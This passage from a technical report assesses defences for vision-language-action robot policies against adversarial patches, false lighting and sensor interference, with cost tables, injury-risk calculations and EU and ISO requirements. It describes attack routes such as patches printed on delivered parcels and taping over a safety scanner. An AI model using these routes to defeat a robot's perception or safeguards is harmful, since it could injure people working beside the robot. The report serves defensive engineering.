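This raised OpenVLA's success rate against UADA from zero to 52.92%. PAD, a patch defence that relies on a separate image-segmentation model, reached 40.83%. RECLAIM's success rate ranged from 38.33% to 54.58% across four existing attacks. Blurring the whole image hardly helped OpenVLA in Wang and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different patch, but the contrast suggests that filtering can help much more when it is strong and local.

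A defense can also work better when it is active only during a detected attack. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) finds an internal feature of a VLA that is associated with a patch and trains a simple detector on the policy's internal state. Suppressing the feature only when the detector raised an alarm improved success under intermittent attacks. Suppressing it all the time substantially reduced success. The same reasoning applies to a strong image filter, which can damage clean images whenever it is on.

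A weaker filter can also add to the protection that training provides. In Luu and colleagues' tests on simpler control tasks, learned rounding slightly improved even an adversarially trained policy. For the consistency check, filtering the joint readings may be more useful than filtering the images, since noisy angles would make the check place the arm in the wrong tiles and cause false alarms.

### What each defence costs

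| Defence | Performance without an attack | Preparation | Extra computation while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, gesture network at 2/255 | 98% → 72% accuracy | An attack at every training step | None |
| ChromaGuard, SmolVLA on the ball task | 79% → 95% success | About two days of training, as without the defence | None |
| VLAGuard, OpenVLA in simulation | 76.8% → 76.7% success | Retraining the encoder on attacked images | None |
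| Consistency check, OpenVLA in simulation | 68% → 68% success | Clean images, a model of the arm and camera calibration | A comparison for every image, and much more after an alarm |
| RECLAIM, OpenVLA | Image unchanged if no edit passes | Clean images, a model of the arm and camera calibration | 549 milliseconds per decision on average |

Whether a loss of clean performance is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If a defence lowers normal success by $a$ points and raises success under attack by $g$ points, it improves the overall success rate only when the share of attacked runs exceeds

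$$\frac{a}{a+g}.$$

In the ball task, training with random hues lowered performance by 30 points in normal light and raised it by about 16 under the spotlight. It would therefore improve average performance only if more than 65% of runs were attacked. A defence that helps under attack without lowering performance in normal light improves the average however rare attacks are. This calculation counts all failures equally, though a harmful failure may matter more than an ordinary one.

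Some defences are too slow for fast tasks. RECLAIM takes 77% less time than PAD, which implies that PAD takes about 2.4 seconds per decision. But in *VLALagBench*, just 100 milliseconds of computing time sharply lowered success when targets moved. The repeated masking in CertVLA, the certified defence by Lu and colleagues, can take longer still. BYOVLA, an older defence that edits images using external models, is also slow. *RobustVLA* reports 50.6 times faster inference than BYOVLA because it needs no such models.

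The consistency study gives no timings. After an alarm, its method needs 16 gradient calculations, plus one more pass through the encoder for each masked tile. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels touches 16 to 25 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, so one image could require up to about 25 extra passes. The method repeats this work for every image while the patch stays in view. The check may therefore take little time in normal operation but slow the robot down during an attack, when late actions are most dangerous.

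Retraining an encoder with VLAGuard would avoid that delay, and an engineer could still add the consistency check to detect attacks that get through. The check would then need new clean reference features, because retraining changes the features the encoder produces.

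## When can a safety-relevant robot rely on a filter?

A safety-relevant robot can rely on a filter to reduce sensor noise that engineers have measured, provided they have tested the policy with the filter on the actual task and the delay it adds does no harm. A filter should never be the only thing that prevents an injury. Engineers should assume that blurring or compressing the image gives little or no protection against patches, false lighting or a moved camera.

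### A safety argument for one robot

In a safety argument, a robot's designers present evidence that they have a particular hazard under control. If the argument relies on a filter, they have to identify the hazard, the class of perturbation that could cause it, the filter's measured effect on that class, and what prevents harm if the filter fails.

Suppose a robot arm packs cups into boxes while a person beside it folds the boxes. A policy guided by one camera chooses the arm's movements. If the policy misjudges the position of a box, the arm could swing too wide and hit the person's head or crush a hand against the bench. Camera noise in fading light, glare from a window, a knocked camera or a printed pattern on a delivered box could each cause this error. A filter affects each of these differently, so a general claim that it makes the robot more robust is not usable here.

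Averaging four successive images halves the standard deviation of independent noise, but delays the picture by 75 milliseconds at 20 images per second. Suppose this filter reduces the arm's dangerous movements from one in 1,000 runs to one in 2,000. At 500 runs a day, the arm would still make a dangerous movement every four days on average, instead of every two, which is too often for anyone to work beside it.

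Now add a protective function that does not depend on the policy, such as a separate scanner that stops the arm when somebody comes too close. Let $r$ be the number of dangerous movements per day and $c$ the share of them whose cause also disables the scanner. For the rest, let $q$ be the probability that the scanner fails to prevent an injury. The expected number of injuries per day is

$$r\,\big(c+(1-c)\,q\big).$$

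With $q$ at one in 100,000 and no shared causes, the robot would injure someone about once in 200,000 working days without the filter and once in 400,000 with it. But if 1% of the unfiltered robot's dangerous movements come from glare that also blinds the scanner, the interval between injuries falls to about 200 working days. Averaging images hardly lengthens that interval, because the glare is still there. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why engineers should look for shared causes before they improve the filter.

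### Protective functions outside the policy

A speed limit is the simplest example. Let $\pi(g(x))$ be the speed that the policy commands from the filtered image $g(x)$. A separate controller can restrict it to

$$v=\max\big(-v_{\max},\ \min(v_{\max},\ \pi(g(x)))\big).$$

The arm then stays within $v_{\max}$ for every possible image, including a realistic false one, so nobody has to list the perturbations or choose a budget. A filter test covers only the perturbations tried. Limiting speed is effective because impact energy grows with the square of speed. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second, but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed.

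Separation monitoring measures the distance between robot and person. Suppose the person approaches at speed $v_h$ while the robot moves towards them at $v_r$. The system takes a time $T_r$ to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a halt in a time $T_s$. To avoid contact, the system must detect the person at a distance of at least

$$S=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+\tfrac12\,v_r\,T_s ,$$

plus a margin for measurement error. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.5, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds, this is about 77 centimetres. If somebody put a filter with a delay of 200 milliseconds in front of the separation sensor, the distance would grow by 42 centimetres. The packing arm has to work within reach of the person, so it cannot stop at every approach. It would instead slow down inside that distance, and a limit on contact force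 would have to cover the remaining risk.

These functions carry a different kind of assurance because engineers can analyse how they fail. A safety-rated stop typically uses duplicate channels and self-tests, and engineers can use the failure rates of its parts to estimate how often a dangerous fault would go unnoticed. A policy has no comparable rate because its errors depend on the images it receives. Liu and colleagues found that research on defences concentrates on checking a robot's actions and monitoring it at runtime. Such a check is independent only if it does not use the perturbed image, since a second neural network that uses the same camera could fail together with the policy.

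Sensor faults can still defeat the protective functions. A scanner that overestimates distance by 20 centimetres triggers too late, and one that covers a single horizontal plane can miss a person leaning over that plane. If the speed limit relies on the same joint encoder as the policy, a faulty encoder gives both of them wrong readings. A controller that estimates contact force from motor current can be wrong if it has not been given the weight of the object in the gripper.

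These functions also don't measure everything that can cause harm. A robot holding a knife can cut someone at low speed and with little force, and a robot that packs the wrong medicine can harm a patient without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance.

### Conditions for relying on the filter

Engineers need to know what the noise is like before they can rely on a filter to remove it. For the packing arm, they could record several thousand images of a still scene in the dimmest permitted light, then measure the size of the noise and its correlation between images. A known reference object would reveal constant errors. The results apply only to that camera and that range of light. If the light falls below the range, the robot should slow down or stop, because nobody has tested the filter in those conditions.

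Engineers must train the policy with the filter, or at least validate it with the filter, at the settings the robot will use. A new blur radius, compression level or camera firmware version changes the images the policy receives, so the engineers have to repeat the tests.

The delay has to be short enough for both the control loop's phase margin and the clearance around the robot. In the earlier example of a loop with a 61-degree phase margin, a delay of 75 milliseconds would use about 21 degrees. An arm moving at one metre per second also travels 7.5 centimetres in that time, which could be the whole gap between the gripper and a person's hand.

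Tests must run in a closed loop on the actual task, and they should count dangerous movements separately from other failures. Suppose that without the filter the arm fails in 20 of 100 runs, swinging towards the person in one and stopping short of the box in the others. With the filter it fails in 10 of 100 runs but swings towards the person in 3 of them. The success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the robot may have become more dangerous.

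Measuring the rate of rare dangerous movements takes many runs. If the arm makes no dangerous movement in $n$ runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the filter halves the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, we would need roughly 47,000 runs with the filter and as many without it. At one minute per run, each set would take about a month of continuous running. Simulation can provide enough runs, but they are useful only if it reproduces the real robot's noise and timing.

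If an attack is plausible, the engineers also need to test the complete system, including the filter and any detector, against adaptive attacks. Without these tests, they should claim in the safety argument only that the filter reduces noise.

### Tasks that can wait and tasks that cannot

A slow sorting task can meet these conditions with moderate trade-offs. An arm that moves large coloured crates can wait half a second for averaged sensor readings to settle. Colour, shape and a second camera all help locate the crate, so the policy can still succeed if the filter removes some fine detail. If the readings disagree, the arm can stop safely as long as the gripper keeps hold of the crate.

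A balancing robot cannot wait, and cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Filter delay also reduces the margin that keeps it upright, and in *ARB4WM* filters helped least when the agent had to balance a pole. A surgical robot can hold still, but doing so may injure the patient if a needle is halfway through tissue that moves with their breathing. Its policy also needs the fine detail that blurring removes. In the telesurgery tests, compression did not help against the lighting-like attack.

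Both robots need a safe response other than an immediate stop, such as a controlled crouch or a handover to the surgeon. That response must work without the filtered camera image.

### What standards and laws require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics. Safety requirements*, published in February 2025, covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace and, as The Robot Report notes, emphasises risk assessment. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the changes in Part 1 include clearer requirements for functional safety, a force test for one class of robots, and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. These changes concern the robot's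 protective functions and security, and none covers filtering a policy's input. Part 1 excludes medical and consumer robots, so it would apply to the packing arm but not to a surgical robot.

The packing arm would also fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, if a manufacturer sold it in the EU after the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command, and an emergency stop may only back up other safeguards. External radiation must not interfere with the machine's operation, and this requirement seems relevant to lasers and electromagnetic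 interference aimed at a camera.

These requirements describe outcomes and neither mention input filters nor rule them out. A manufacturer who uses a filter would still have to show that the whole machine meets the requirements.

The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to identify software and data critical to meeting its safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must keep evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If a safety argument depends on a filter, the filter's code and settings would presumably count as critical. A printed patch doesn't corrupt software, so the rule on external influences fits it better.

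A customer who adds a filter to a robot after buying it may have to check whether this is a "substantial modification". The term covers digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that make certain further protective measures necessary. A filter that delays images from a camera used to detect people might qualify.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses learned systems directly. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be resilient to errors and faults and have cybersecurity measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. A filter could be one of those measures, but the article does not specify how much protection is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the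 standards and measurement methods that would put them into practice. They also distinguish adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts between training and real conditions. Testing a filter against noise covers only a small part of either.

Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to the packing arm. An EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where Article 15 has no direct effect (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Instead, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show conformity until standards for such AI exist under the Machinery Regulation.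 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none exist yet, but that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

Medical devices remain in the part of the annex to which Article 15 can apply directly. The obligations now start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in such products and on 2 December 2027 for the separate high-risk uses listed in the Act. Systems that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but this does not show that they are robust to ordinary changes in operating conditions.

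*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a vocabulary for describing attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and describes the limits of common mitigations. The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Engineers can use it to write a threat model, but not as approval for a filter.

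### How much white-box attacks matter in a closed facility

Some engineers would largely discount white-box attacks when assessing a robot behind a locked door. Outsiders cannot easily reach its video stream, and the weights of a privately fine-tuned policy may never leave the company. An insider who can reach the robot could do harm more simply by loosening a bolt or changing the motor commands. Published attacks are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen, and Liu and colleagues stress that their paper counts measure only research attention. Exaggerating the threat can make a robot less safe if it leads engineers to choose a defence that causes more ordinary mistakes, as adversarial training has done.

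The opposing view is that physical security does not control everything the camera sees. Someone can send a parcel with a patch printed on it to a warehouse, and may need only a public encoder similar to the robot's to design the patch. The resulting failure may look like an ordinary perception error, unlike one caused by a loosened bolt. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers and others have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, and that these attacks are becoming more sophisticated. White-box tests can also reveal possible accidents that random tests miss, since natural sensor errors can be as large as the perturbations that helped topple the ANYmal robot.

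Much of the disagreement comes from using white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the filter's design, for two purposes. They are appropriate for testing whether a filter stops attacks, because a filter that works only while its design stays secret is a weak basis for a safety claim. But the attack success rates they produce are probably far too high to forecast what will happen in a closed facility.

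How much attack testing a robot needs should depend largely on whether objects from outside enter the camera's view and whether the policy uses a public encoder. A robot with private weights that handles only parts made in the same building needs less testing than one that unpacks strangers' parcels with an openly released policy. A robot also needs more testing if no independent function would prevent an injury. Even where one exists, an attacker can undermine the earlier calculation for the packing arm, because someone who can put a patch on the bench may also be able to tape over the scanner. Engineers should therefore test whether covering the scanner stops the arm.

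### What a filter can be credited with

The table assumes that independent protective functions are in place and that the filter's delay fits the task.

| Perturbation | Credit for the filter | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor noise | The measured reduction in dangerous movements | Noise recordings in the worst permitted conditions and closed-loop tests with the filter |
| Constant error or slow drift | None for averaging | Calibration against a second sensor or a known reference |
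| Blur, glare or dirt | Partial repair, only for the types of damage tested | Tests with real lenses, and a safe response when damage hides part of the workspace |
| Changed lighting | At most, correction of uniform changes in brightness and contrast | Tests across the site's full range of light, including shadows and saturated pixels |
| Moved camera | None for smoothing | A calibration check before work starts and tests from displaced viewpoints |
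| Faint digital pattern | Only the protection that remains under adaptive attack | Adaptive closed-loop tests and a secured video link |
| Patch or textured object | None for blurring or compressing the whole image, and limited credit for local repair | Physical trials with patterns optimised against the complete defence |
| Interference with the sensor hardware | None if the image is destroyed | Tests with real interference and a safe response that does not use the affected sensor |
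| Realistic false images | None | A check against a sensor the attacker does not control |
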